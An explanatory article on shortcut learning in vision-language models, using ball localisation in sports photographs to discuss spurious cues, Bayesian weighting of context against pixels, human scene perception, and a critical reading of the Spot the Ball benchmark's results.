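# Shortcut learning and spurious cues in multimodal models, with finding the ball in sports images as the worked case

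## What is a shortcut, and what makes a cue spurious?

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained AI model reaches right answers by a rule that its makers did not intend and that fails once conditions change. For example, a model asked to find the ball in a photograph of a volleyball player leaping at the net with one arm raised might correctly place it at the player's hand. The model may have detected the ball, or it may have inferred the ball's position from the arm, since photographers like to catch the moment of contact. We cannot tell which from the answer alone. We might be able to tell by testing the model on a second photograph, in which the player has jumped as a decoy and the ball is on its way to a teammate three metres away.

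Target evidence is the part of the input that determines the answer, here the pixels of the ball. Context is everything else, including the players, the court, the camera's framing and even the wording of the question. A spurious cue is a feature, such as a player's raised arm, that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold in other data. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, works on familiar data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. Grounding is the degree to which an answer is based on the target evidence, so a model that finds the ball from the arm alone has given a correct answer with poor grounding.

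### How a picture becomes an answer

The models in question are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, sometimes with coordinates. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, divides the usual design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. LLaVA-1.5, an older and simple example, shows the steps, which Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, lay out:

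1. The system pads the picture to a square and shrinks it to 336 pixels a side.
2. The encoder divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it.
3. A small network, the connector, converts each list into the form in which the language model receives words. The picture is now 576 tokens, a token being the unit a language model works in (for text, a word or part of one).
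4. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

The newer Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) keep the three parts but merge each two-by-two block of patch features into one token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no separate encoder. Instead, a single matrix multiplication converts raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into inputs for the language model.

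The ball can be a tiny part of this input. In a broadcast frame 1,920 pixels wide, a ball might measure 40 pixels across. After LLaVA shrinks the frame, the ball measures 7 pixels and fills about a quarter of one 14-pixel-wide patch, out of 576 patches. A player 300 pixels tall still spans nearly four patches from head to foot. Newer designs lose less detail. InternVL-3.5, the other model family that Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied, cuts a large picture into tiles, processes each in detail and adds a thumbnail of the whole. But none of these designs labels the ball's tokens as evidence and the players' tokens as context. The language model combines them all, using weights learned in training.

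The question is part of that mixture too. "Where is the ball?", for example, implies that there is a ball. A language prior is the answer a model favours based on the words alone, and *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes models that answer questions about pictures from such priors without using the picture.

Models usually output the location as text. In the sample code on Google Cloud's documentation page *Bounding box detection*, a location is four numbers on a scale from 0 to 1,000, with the vertical position first, which the program then converts to pixels. On a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the output 200, 600, 237, 621 means a box about 40 pixels square whose top left corner is 1,152 pixels from the left edge and 216 from the top. *GroundAnything* (2026) instead uses a thousand special coordinate tokens and reserves the word "None" for an absent target. *Jag* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026)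 computes all four coordinates at once from the model's internal state rather than writing them out. None of these outputs shows what the model based it on, so coordinates inferred from an arm look the same as coordinates read off a ball. A model can also output coordinates when the picture contains no ball. Researchers call this a hallucinated detection, meaning a report that an object is present, or a location for it, when it is not in the image.

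### Scoring a location

Localisation means saying where an object is, by a point, a grid cell or a bounding box, which is an upright rectangle drawn tightly around the object. The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = shared area / (predicted area + true area − shared area)

Suppose the true box is 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.6. Zhu and colleagues would count this prediction as correct because their threshold is 0.5. Schaumlöffel and colleagues average the success rates at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the prediction passes only the first. If the error grows to 20 pixels, the IoU drops to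 0.33 and the prediction fails at all three thresholds.

IoU measures a box's position, not the cues the model used to place it, but a stricter score makes a shortcut less likely to succeed. For this ball, a box of the right size passes at 0.5 only if it lands within about 13 pixels sideways of the true one. A guess based on the hand's position will often miss by more than that. A guess based on the arm has a much better chance when the score uses a coarse grid. *Spot The Ball* (Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides each sports picture into 60 cells, and on a full broadcast frame such a cell would be nearly five balls wide.

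### The original account

The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper mainly covers image classifiers, which choose one label for a picture. It brings together failures that researchers had been reporting separately under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to cues from its audience).

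"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates the problem with a toy experiment, in which a small network was trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned the positions. The training pictures didn't rule this out, since at least three rules fitted them: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, as the moons were smaller than the stars.

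Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they succeed. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut succeeds on new examples from the same source (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., data) but fails on data that differ systematically (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., data). The intended rule succeeds on both. Most benchmarks of the time drew their test and training pictures from the same source, so a model could score well on them using either a shortcut or the intended rule.

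Cases outside the laboratory follow the same pattern. Classifiers that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and a network could label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

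Shortcut learning persists, although models have changed enormously since 2020 and the failures of one old network are no guide to a current system. *SPELUNKA* (2026) still describes vision-language models as prone to spurious correlations. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024), a set of 2,400 questions for multimodal models, extends the distinction between core and spurious features to both the picture and the question. The right response needs the core features but not the spurious ones. The benchmark sorts spurious cues into nine kinds, including background, co-occurring objects, relative size, lighting and camera angle. A photograph of a ball can contain several of these at once.

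### How to score 90% without the ball

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs. In 90 of them, the ball is at the highest hand in the picture, and in the other 10 it is far from any player. One model uses a hand rule, which points to the highest hand. Another uses a ball rule, which finds the ball by its own pixels. Because balls are small and often blurred, the ball rule succeeds only 90% of the time in both kinds of photograph. A second test set contains equal numbers of the two kinds.

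| Where the ball is | Familiar set: photographs | Hand rule correct | Ball rule correct | New set: photographs | Hand rule correct | Ball rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the highest hand | 90 | 90 | 81 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Far from any player | 10 | 0 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 90 |

Both models score 90% on the familiar set, even though the hand rule uses no information from the ball. On the new set, the hand rule's score drops to 50%. A model can also rely on a cue only partly. One that used each rule on a random half of the pictures would score, on average, 90% on the familiar set and 70% on the new one.

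The rows are more informative than the totals. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares average error with worst-group error, where a group is one combination of right answer and spurious attribute. Even on the familiar set, where the two rules tie on average, the hand rule gets 0% of its worst group right and the ball rule gets 90%. Measuring worst-group error, however, requires knowing which groups to count.

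Such a rule would work less well in some real collections. In the 150 soccer, basketball and volleyball pictures used by Balamurugan and colleagues, 52.2% of the balls lay near a player, and "near a player" does not specify which player. The hand rule also suits volleyball poorly, because players strike the ball rather than hold it.

### Correlation, reliance and harm

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate a correlation in the data, a model's reliance on that correlation, and the harm that follows when the correlation no longer holds. The 90 photographs with the ball at the hand create a correlation between hand and ball position, which exists whether or not anyone trains a model on them. Reliance is a property of a model, and harm depends on where people use the model.

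*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on instructions in words, puts the first distinction into symbols. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information the task needs, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. The correlation is

I_train(T; Z) > 0,

where I is mutual information, a quantity that equals zero only when two things are independent. This line describes the training data and leaves the robot out. Reliance appears in the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The intended policy is π(A | U, T), which chooses an action from the relevant visual information and the instruction. The shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z), in which the cue has taken the instruction's place.

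To tell shortcut failures from other failures, the experimenters swap the cues. If task A always came with cue A in training, and task B with cue B, they give the robot task A with cue B and watch which task it attempts. Their shortcut rate is the share of all such episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests. Episodes in which it attempts the right task but fails do not add to the shortcut rate. A volleyball test can do the same by placing the ball far from the raised hand and counting answers that land on the hand separately from all other wrong answers.

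This matters because correlation, reliance and harm can each occur without the others. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over a picture, could not by design have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons, even though the correlation was present. A club that only tags pictures of spikes, all from one camera, may use a model that follows the hand rule for years without noticing. A model that marks a white shoe as the ball may have made that error without relying on the players. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore not enough to prove either a shortcut or grounding.

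Showing that a model relies on a cue therefore requires an intervention or a look inside the model. One way to intervene is with a counterfactual image, a copy of a picture with one thing changed, such as the position of the ball. An experimenter can then check whether the model's answer changes too. These images are commonly made by inpainting, which removes part of an image and fills the gap with plausible background. To look inside the model, an experimenter can use an attribution map, a heat map that estimates how much each image region contributed to an output.

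### Spurious for which question?

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious when neither causes the other and they are correlated by coincidence or because of a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Although this correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, it can still be used to predict tides.

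Machine-learning researchers seldom use "spurious" in the causal sense. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 of them. More often, authors objected to a correlation because it does not generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does social or ethical harm (80) or is not something a human would use (53). Some authors gave more than one of these reasons.

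Whether the raised arm counts as spurious depends on the definition. It is not spurious under the statistical definition, since the player raises it because the ball is coming. It is not spurious by the human standard either, since any spectator would glance at it. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the output captions a photograph or helps a referee. The arm is spurious because it is irrelevant and does not generalise. When the ball is in plain view, its own pixels show where it is, and the arm can point somewhere else.

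That verdict holds for only one question. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which an angler holds up a tench. The only label is "tench", so the angler counts as background, but someone who wants to know what is happening in the picture needs to know about the angler as well as the fish. Similarly, the arm in the volleyball photograph becomes target evidence if the question is which player is attacking. And if a blocker's body hides the ball, the arm may be the best evidence left, and how much weight it deserves is then a matter of probability.

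## When is it a mistake to find the ball from the players?

Whether a model should use the players to find the ball depends on what is in the picture and what the user has asked. Take a soccer photograph in which a midfielder swings a leg while two defenders turn towards the midfielder's boot. An experimenter can use it to set three tasks that look almost identical:

- The ball is visible and the model must locate it. The ball's own pixels determine the answer. The players are a supplement, useful for deciding where to look first or which of two white blobs is more likely to be the ball.
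- The experimenter has removed the ball by inpainting, tells the model so and asks where it was. Now the players are the only evidence. Spot the Ball is a task of this kind, and Balamurugan and colleagues found that people rely heavily on pose and gaze to do it.
- The experimenter has removed the ball and simply asks, "Where is the ball?" The players still suggest a place, but they are no ground for reporting a ball there. A good answer is that no ball is visible, perhaps followed by a guess that the model labels as a guess.

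The answer "at the midfielder's boot" could therefore be a correct location, a sensible inference or a hallucinated detection. Hallucinated detections can also occur with unedited photographs, because the ball may be out of frame or hidden behind players.

### Weighing the players against the pixels

Bayes' rule gives the weight that context deserves. For two candidate places, it takes the form

posterior odds = prior odds from context × likelihood ratio from the pixels

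The prior odds are how much more likely the ball is to be in one place than the other, going by everything except the ball's pixels. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable those pixels would be if the ball were in that place rather than the other.

Suppose that in photographs like this one, the ball is at a player's foot nine times as often as it is in the air. This photograph also has a round white patch above the players, which is 50 times as probable if the ball is in the air as it is if the ball is at the foot. The odds that the ball is in the air are then 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. Without the context from the players, the probability would be about 98%. The extra doubt is reasonable because white patches are sometimes floodlights.

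Suppose a model gives the pixels too little weight. We can represent this by raising the likelihood ratio to a power below 1. A power of 0.3 reduces the 50 to about 3.2. The odds then favor the foot by 9 to 3.2, so the model picks it with about 74% confidence. Context and pixels balance at a power of about 0.56, which reduces the 50 to 9.

Like the hand rule in volleyball, this model would score 90% on an ordinary test. Out of 1,000 such photographs, it is right on the 900 with the ball at the foot and wrong on the 100 with the ball in the air. A model that gives the pixels full weight places the ball at the white patch. With a likelihood ratio of 50, the patch is in the wrong place in one photograph out of 51, so that model gets about 980 right, including 98 of the 100 with the ball in the air.

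One wrong answer doesn't show which part of the calculation failed. A second model could give the pixels their full weight but put the odds from context at 139 to 1 in favour of the foot, and it would also pick the foot with 74% confidence. Erasing the white patch would distinguish the two models, because the first would then favour the foot by 9 to 1 and the second by 139 to 1.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used this kind of separation on real models. They paired pictures with text that contradicted them, such as a photograph of a blue sky with a passage that described it as grey. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages, and measured how strongly each model favoured each answer given the question alone, then with the text, with the picture and with both. They then fitted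 a simple rule that adds up the log-odds from the question, the text and the picture, with one fixed weight for the text and another for the picture. For four small open models, the rule accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in their preferences.

The weight on the picture plays the same role as the power of 0.3, because taking logs turns a power into a multiplier. Barua and colleagues found weights from 0.59 to 0.93 across seven models and three sets of pictures. The weights were closer to 1 when they fitted the rule to averages instead of single examples. In the ball example, a weight of 0.59 would put the air barely ahead at 53%, and a weight of 0.93 would put it at 81%. A power of 0.3 is therefore a heavier discount than any of these weights. However, weights for pictures against text may not apply to the ball against the players.

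The same experiments show why following the context does not by itself prove that a model discounts the picture. The text usually stated its answer outright, so it was stronger evidence than the picture. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B gave the picture more weight than the text on all three sets, yet it still leaned towards the text's answer on one of them.

Context should also count for more as the visual evidence gets weaker. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that the language prior's influence grew in five of six models as the colour evidence in a picture weakened. It is unclear whether it grew by the right amount, because the paper's Bayesian prediction failed a calibration check. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, also found that capable models often adapt to noisy cues as Bayes' rule requires, but that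 high accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

Bayes' rule also covers the case where the ball has been removed, if "no visible ball" is one of the candidates. Suppose that 19 out of 20 such photographs contain a visible ball, and that a model misses one visible ball in 50 but never mistakes anything else for a ball. If the model finds nothing, the odds that a ball is visible fall from 19:1 to 0.38:1, a probability of about 28%. A model that still reports a ball at the boot has given too little weight to its failure to find one.

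### What people do

People use scenes to guide their search, and *Contextual guidance of eye movements and attention in real-world scenes* (Torralba, Oliva and colleagues, 2006) presents a Bayesian model of how they do it. One part of the model scores each spot by how much its colours and edges stand out. The other uses the overall layout of the scene to predict where the target should be. In practice, it mostly predicts the target's height in the picture, because pedestrians, for example, tend to appear in one horizontal band but can be anywhere along it.

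To test the model, the researchers had 24 students count people, paintings or mugs in photographs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The model marked the most promising fifth of each picture. In pictures that contained a target, this region captured 73% of the students' first five fixations (the points where the gaze rests), compared with 58% when the model used only what stood out visually. The other students' fixations predicted a student's fixations better than the target's position did. When searching for people, students looked in much the same places even in pictures with nobody in them.

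This model also raises its local evidence to an exponent, 0.05, which is far smaller than 0.3. Torralba and colleagues chose that value because they had trained the two parts separately, and one part would otherwise have dominated the product. Their local evidence measured how unusual a spot looked, not how much it resembled the target, so the figure is not comparable with the ball example. But it does show that discounting the evidence can improve the answer when a model's raw likelihood ratio overstates it. The 50 in the ball example deserved full weight only because we stipulated that it was accurate.

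In that study, context influenced where people looked, and they could then check what was there. But context can also affect whether people notice what they are looking at. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, gave 60 people one second to decide whether a computer-generated scene contained a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. In some scenes the object was three to four times its normal size, and people missed these giant objects more often than normal ones. Even when they looked straight at the object, they missed 24% of the giants and 12% of the normal ones. People almost always found an equally large toothbrush when the whole bathroom was enlarged to match, so the toothbrush's size on the screen did not explain the misses.

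Three object detectors of the time did not share this weakness but had a different one. One of them, Faster R-CNN, gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard next to a hand was a mobile phone, even though the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. People seldom made this kind of mistake. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that missing giant toothbrushes is a by-product of ignoring objects of the wrong size, a useful strategy that saves time and prevents false alarms. It does little harm because giant toothbrushes are rare. People also missed fewer of them by the end of the experiment, after seeing several. The detectors were not vision-language models and are long out of date, so the comparison does not show whether current models share the human weakness.

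Psychologists have also argued about whether context changes what people see or only what they report. In an early experiment by Biederman and colleagues, participants read the name of an object, saw a scene and judged whether the object was in it. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* recounts Hollingworth and Henderson's objection that people might just be more willing to say yes when the object fits the scene. Participants did wrongly report absent objects more often in scenes where those objects would fit.

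To tell the two apart, researchers use a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose that in fitting scenes people say yes to 80% of the objects that are present and 40% of those that are absent, while in unfitting scenes the figures are 60% and 20%. People find more of the objects in fitting scenes, but d′ is about 1.1 in both. Context has made them say yes more often without making them any better at telling present from absent.

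Markov and Võ (2025) note in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* that some early findings proved hard to replicate. Later experimenters asked people to name the object instead, which avoids the yes-or-no bias. There is also evidence that context affects perception itself. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes brain recordings in which a degraded object in its usual scene produced activity in the visual cortex much like that from a clear picture of the object alone.

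### Efficient vision or a defect?

One view is that good vision consists of using context. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) gives the examples of a car wheel that nobody could identify from its own pixels and a keyboard that is hard to recognise in a poor image without the desk around it. Torralba and colleagues call scene layout an "efficient shortcut" and mean it as praise.

The opposing view is that a model asked about the ball should rely on the ball's own appearance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as relying on spurious features instead of relevant ones. Much of the disagreement is about when context is used "instead of" relevant features. People who defend using context usually have in mind a wheel or a blurred keyboard, where the relevant features are weak, while people who object to it have in mind a ball in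 plain view.

Experiments on vision-language models have found that relying on scene context can both help and hurt. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) replaced objects in ordinary photographs with others that fit the scene to varying degrees, then asked six models to name the object in a given region. The models correctly named about 80% of the original objects, but only about 40% of the replacements that had little to do with the scene.

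Some of that gap could come from the editing, since an artificial object may be hard to recognise. But the experimenters also covered the surroundings with visual noise and left the object alone. Accuracy on the ill-fitting objects rose, and it rose further with more noise. The object's pixels had not changed, so the surroundings must have caused some of the errors.

Adding moderate noise to the object instead showed the benefit. The models still named about half of the original objects, but almost none of the replacements of a different kind. They did badly even on replacements that suited the scene. This suggests that the models often named the most likely object for that spot, which happened to be correct when the original object was still there.

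In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) explain such errors as in the ball example: when the object's own region gives weak evidence, the model relies on what it expects from the scene. They took 50 questions about whether a photograph contained some object, kept the photographs and asked about different objects. Half of the new questions were about objects that were present but out of place, and half were about objects that suited the scene but were absent. Four models' F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false reports, fell from between 96 and 100 on the original questions to about 60 on the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the four, also missed a train in an office and reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

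Li and colleagues attribute the drop to context alone because the photographs were the same. This goes a little too far, since the objects were different, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or harder to see. Their larger benchmark gives a partial check. GPT-5 found 94% of large objects in an older test and 84% in the new one, where the objects did not suit their scenes. For small objects, the figures were 78% and 68%. Size affects detection, but it doesn't account for the whole gap.

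### Testing a criterion

One way to reconcile the two views is to treat using context as an error when it overrides available evidence of the target itself, or when the model reports an inference as an observation. This rule works for the three tasks at the start of the section, but it needs some refinement for harder cases.

Context overrides the pixels only when the model gives the pixels too little weight, not whenever the two disagree. If the white patch favoured the air by only 5 to 1, the combined odds would still favour the foot by 9 to 5, so the foot would be the best answer, with a probability of 64%. If the ball then turned out to be in the air, the answer would be wrong, but the model would have used the context correctly.

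The criterion also has to apply to a model's rule, not only to its individual answers. In the 900 photographs with the ball at the foot, the model that discounts the pixels seems to do nothing wrong, because the players' positions suggest the place where the ball actually is. Its rule is still faulty, because it would have given the same answer if the ball had been somewhere else.

"Available" is also ambiguous, because evidence can be in the photograph without reaching the language model. A ball that is obvious to the user may shrink to 7 pixels in LLaVA-1.5's input, and the language model may receive almost no trace of it. In that case the remedy would be a higher-resolution input, and telling the model to ignore the players would only remove the evidence it had left.

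The giant toothbrush is a different case because people were looking straight at it. By this criterion, missing it is an error. This removes part of the dispute, because Eckstein and colleagues are defending a strategy that works well across ordinary scenes, and that strategy can still lead to a mistake in a particular scene.

Whether a model has reported an inference as an observation depends partly on the question. Merlo and colleagues told the models to give only the object's name, so a model would have to answer "laptop" whether it recognised the laptop or guessed it from the desk. Asking for the ball's coordinates creates the same problem. A fair test for false sightings has to allow the answer "no ball is visible", and a user who wants a guess can ask for one.

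The criterion misses one kind of error. Suppose the experimenter has removed the ball from a soccer photograph and said so, and a model trained mostly on basketball guesses that the ball was in a player's hands. The model had no target evidence to override, and it presented its answer as a guess, but its prior odds are wrong for soccer. This is a failure to generalise, which Bell and Wang treat as a separate problem from irrelevance to the task.

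Bayes' rule cannot prevent this, because it takes the prior odds as given. A model might learn odds of 9 to 1 that the ball is at the foot and then be used on a collection in which the ball is in the air half the time. If a faint patch favoured the air by 5 to 1, the model would still pick the foot, although the ball would be in the air in 83% of such cases.

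## How do models locate a ball that has been removed?

A model can reasonably rely on context to locate a ball that has been removed from an image, but it still matters which context it uses. Where a goalkeeper is looking narrows down the ball's position far more than the fact that a goalkeeper is present.

Balamurugan and colleagues designed Spot the Ball, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, to compare how well people and models locate a removed ball. People picked a correct place 19% to 34% of the time, depending on the sport, and no model exceeded 17%. The researchers attribute this gap to models falling back on simple spatial rules, such as guessing near a player or near the centre of the picture, while people follow gaze and pose. If so, the models' shortcut is to use coarse context instead of informative context. The paper's figures support the claim about guessing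 near players better than the claim about guessing near the centre.

### The pictures, the people and the models

The pictures are frames from YouTube videos, which went through a mostly automatic process:

1. The researchers searched for broadcast footage using words such as "best" and "highlights", and took about one frame per second.
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, kept the frames that resembled a description of players in action with a ball.
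3. YOLOv8, an object detector, located the ball and the players. A filter kept frames with exactly one ball, which had to be close to players without overlapping them.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did the inpainting, while masks protected the players. The researchers then looked for leftover shadows and smudges by hand.
5. A grid of 6 rows and 10 columns went over the picture, so that an answer is a label such as F4.

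The test set has 50 pictures each from soccer, volleyball and three-a-side basketball. The same process produced another 3,000 soccer pictures for training and analysis.

For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 176 people online and excluded 26 who failed to click on the ball in check pictures where it was visible, which left 50 people per sport. Each person saw all 50 pictures from one sport and made three guesses per picture by clicking, with a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy.

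The four models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All were small or inexpensive, and all are old by late 2026. Each received three prompts:

- The base prompt says that the ball has been removed and asks for a reason and the likeliest cell.
- The cue-directed prompt adds that the players' positions and where they are looking can help.
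- The chain-of-thought prompt starts with three questions about where the players are, where they are looking and how they are positioned. The model then receives its own answers as notes and picks a cell.

The models answered each of the first two prompts 50 times per picture and the last prompt 20 times per picture. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, was 0.6.

Three of the benchmark's measures matter most here. Accuracy is

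accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ∈ Gᵢ]

where N is the number of pictures, ŷᵢ is the guess for picture i, Gᵢ is the set of cells that contain part of the ball, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The near-player rate is the share of guesses for which

min_b dist(p, b) ≤ 0.08 D

where p is the centre of the guessed cell, b runs over the boxes around the players, and D is the picture's diagonal. The centre ratio is

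centre ratio = share of guesses in the central window / share of true ball cells in that window

The window is 3 rows by 5 columns, or 15 of the 60 cells. A ratio above 1 means guesses land in the middle more often than the ball does.

### What blind guessing would score

A score of 17% is well above chance when there are 60 cells to choose from. A soccer ball touches 2.27 cells on average, so a randomly chosen cell is right 2.27/60 = 3.8% of the time. The central window's 15 cells hold 36.3% of the ball's cells, or 0.363 × 2.27 = 0.82 per picture, so a random choice among them is right 0.82/15 = 5.5% of the time.

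The paper also gives the ball's average distance from the centre of the picture, which is roughly the average error of always guessing the centre. We can compare this with the average errors of people and models.

| | Soccer | Volleyball | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cell is correct | 3.8% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Random central cell is correct | 5.5% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Average miss, always pointing to the middle | 123 pixels | 188 pixels | 163 pixels |
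| Average miss, best model and prompt | 133 pixels | 143 pixels | 119 pixels |
| Average miss, people | 113 pixels | 72 pixels | 69 pixels |

The best model score, 17%, is nearly twice the highest of these accuracy baselines, so that model must have been getting some information from the picture. In soccer, however, a guesser who always pointed to the middle would have been closer to the ball, on average, than any model with any prompt, and within about 10 pixels of the human average distance. People's advantage in soccer was in picking the exact cell, which they did 19% of the time. In volleyball and basketball, they were also much closer when they missed.

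How much better people are than models depends on how Balamurugan and colleagues scored the three clicks, which they leave unclear. If a picture counted as solved when any of the three was right, random clicking would score 10% to 12%. People's 34% in basketball could then come from single guesses that were right only 11% of the time, which is worse than the best model. It seems more likely that each click counted separately, because the accuracy formula has one guess per picture. In that case, the human figures include second and third choices, and people's first guesses in basketball were probably right more than 34% of the time.

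Inpainting can leave a faint smudge where the ball was, and people may also have used this unintended cue to find the ball without looking at the players. The manual check makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### Is guessing near a player a shortcut?

The main evidence that the models follow a crude rule is that about 90% of their guesses fell near a player, compared with 65% to 75% of people's guesses and 52.2% of the ball's true positions.

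A guesser can exceed the true rate and still be guessing sensibly, though. Suppose that the players and their surroundings take up 20 of the 60 cells, and that the ball is somewhere in those cells in 52% of pictures. If we assume the ball touches only one cell, each cell near a player has a 2.6% chance of containing it, and each of the other 40 cells has a 1.2% chance. With no further information, the best policy is to guess near a player every time, which gives a near-player rate of 100%. People also exceeded 52.2%, presumably for the same reason.

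Only 10 out of 100 guesses are away from the players, which suggests that the models got little from the pictures that would justify a guess in open space. It does not show whether they failed to read the players' gaze or ignored it. The ball is away from the players in about 48 out of 100 cases, so even if all 10 guesses were right, the models would find only about one in five of those balls.

The threshold for "near" is also loose. On a widescreen picture, 8% of the diagonal is about the size of one grid cell, so any point within about one cell of a player counts as near. With ten players in a typical volleyball frame, these areas cover a lot of the court. The comparison doesn't include how often random cells fall near a player, which would show how much of the 90% comes from crowding alone.

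Balamurugan and colleagues describe how they set the threshold in the paper's supplement. They tried a range of distances and overlaps and chose the pair that gave a high average of two rates, the share of guesses near a player and the share whose cell overlaps a player. The first rate can only rise as the permitted distance grows, and the second can only rise as the required overlap shrinks. Maximising their average therefore favours loose definitions of "near" and "overlapping", whether or not those definitions distinguish people from models. Neighbouring settings gave almost the same average, so this particular choice may not have mattered much.

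The selection of pictures affects the result in two opposite ways. The filter required a ball close to players, so it removed long passes and high clearances, where guessing near a player would fail. This makes guessing near a player look better than it would in ordinary footage. But the filter also removed balls that overlapped a player, such as a basketball held against the chest or a soccer ball between a dribbler's feet. A model that had correctly learned how often players hold or dribble a ball would then guess too close to the players in these pictures. None of the prompts mentioned that such pictures were missing.

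Accounts of the filter disagree, so it is hard to know how strictly it worked. The paper describes keeping balls that do not overlap players, while an earlier poster by Balamurugan and colleagues describes using overlap to confirm that a player was interacting with the ball. The results also seem to conflict. The paper reports that only 20.9% of true balls were in cells that overlapped a player, but the supplement reports that "most predicted or true ball regions" overlapped players, with a median overlap of about 0.56. These statements could both be correct if the supplement pooled guesses with true positions, since each picture had only one true position and 200 model guesses from the base prompt alone. If the supplement's statement also applies to true balls on their own, one of the figures is wrong. The 52.2% figure depends on the same player boxes, so it is best treated as approximate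 too.

A model that guesses near the wrong player while everyone in the picture looks elsewhere would be more direct evidence of a shortcut. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini's guesses gather near the feet of players on the right, while people's guesses follow the gaze of the player in the centre. In another, Gemini picks the wrong player as the one with the ball. These examples show that the error happens but not how often, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

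The models did worst in volleyball, which hints that they may place the ball near a player or a hand, since both rules should work equally poorly in that sport. But volleyball frames also had the most players and the smallest, at about 6,600 pixels each compared with 20,000 in basketball. Difficulty making out the players would also produce this pattern.

### The claim about the centre

The evidence for a centre shortcut is much weaker. Favouring the centre is sensible, since the central window covers a quarter of the grid but holds 36% to 56% of the ball's cells. Balamurugan and colleagues argue that models favour it too much, because the models' overall centre ratios are all above 1.2. However, their results for each sport do not fit this explanation.

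| | Soccer | Volleyball | Basketball | Overall, as reported | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.16 | 1.60 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 0.99 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 1.1 |
| GPT | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 1.0 |
| Llama | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 1.26 | 0.8 |
| Qwen | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 1.26 | 0.8 |

In soccer and basketball, people favoured the centre more than any model did. In volleyball, only Gemini favoured it more than people did, and only slightly. In basketball, all four models guessed in the centre less often than the ball was there.

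The reported overall ratios also don't follow from the ratios for the three sports. With equal numbers of pictures, the overall ratio should lie between the lowest and highest of the three. For people, Llama and Qwen, the overall ratio is higher than the ratio for any single sport. The last column combines each sport's ratio with the share of balls the paper reports for the window. By this calculation, Gemini has a slight centre bias, GPT has almost none, and Llama and Qwen are biased away from the centre.

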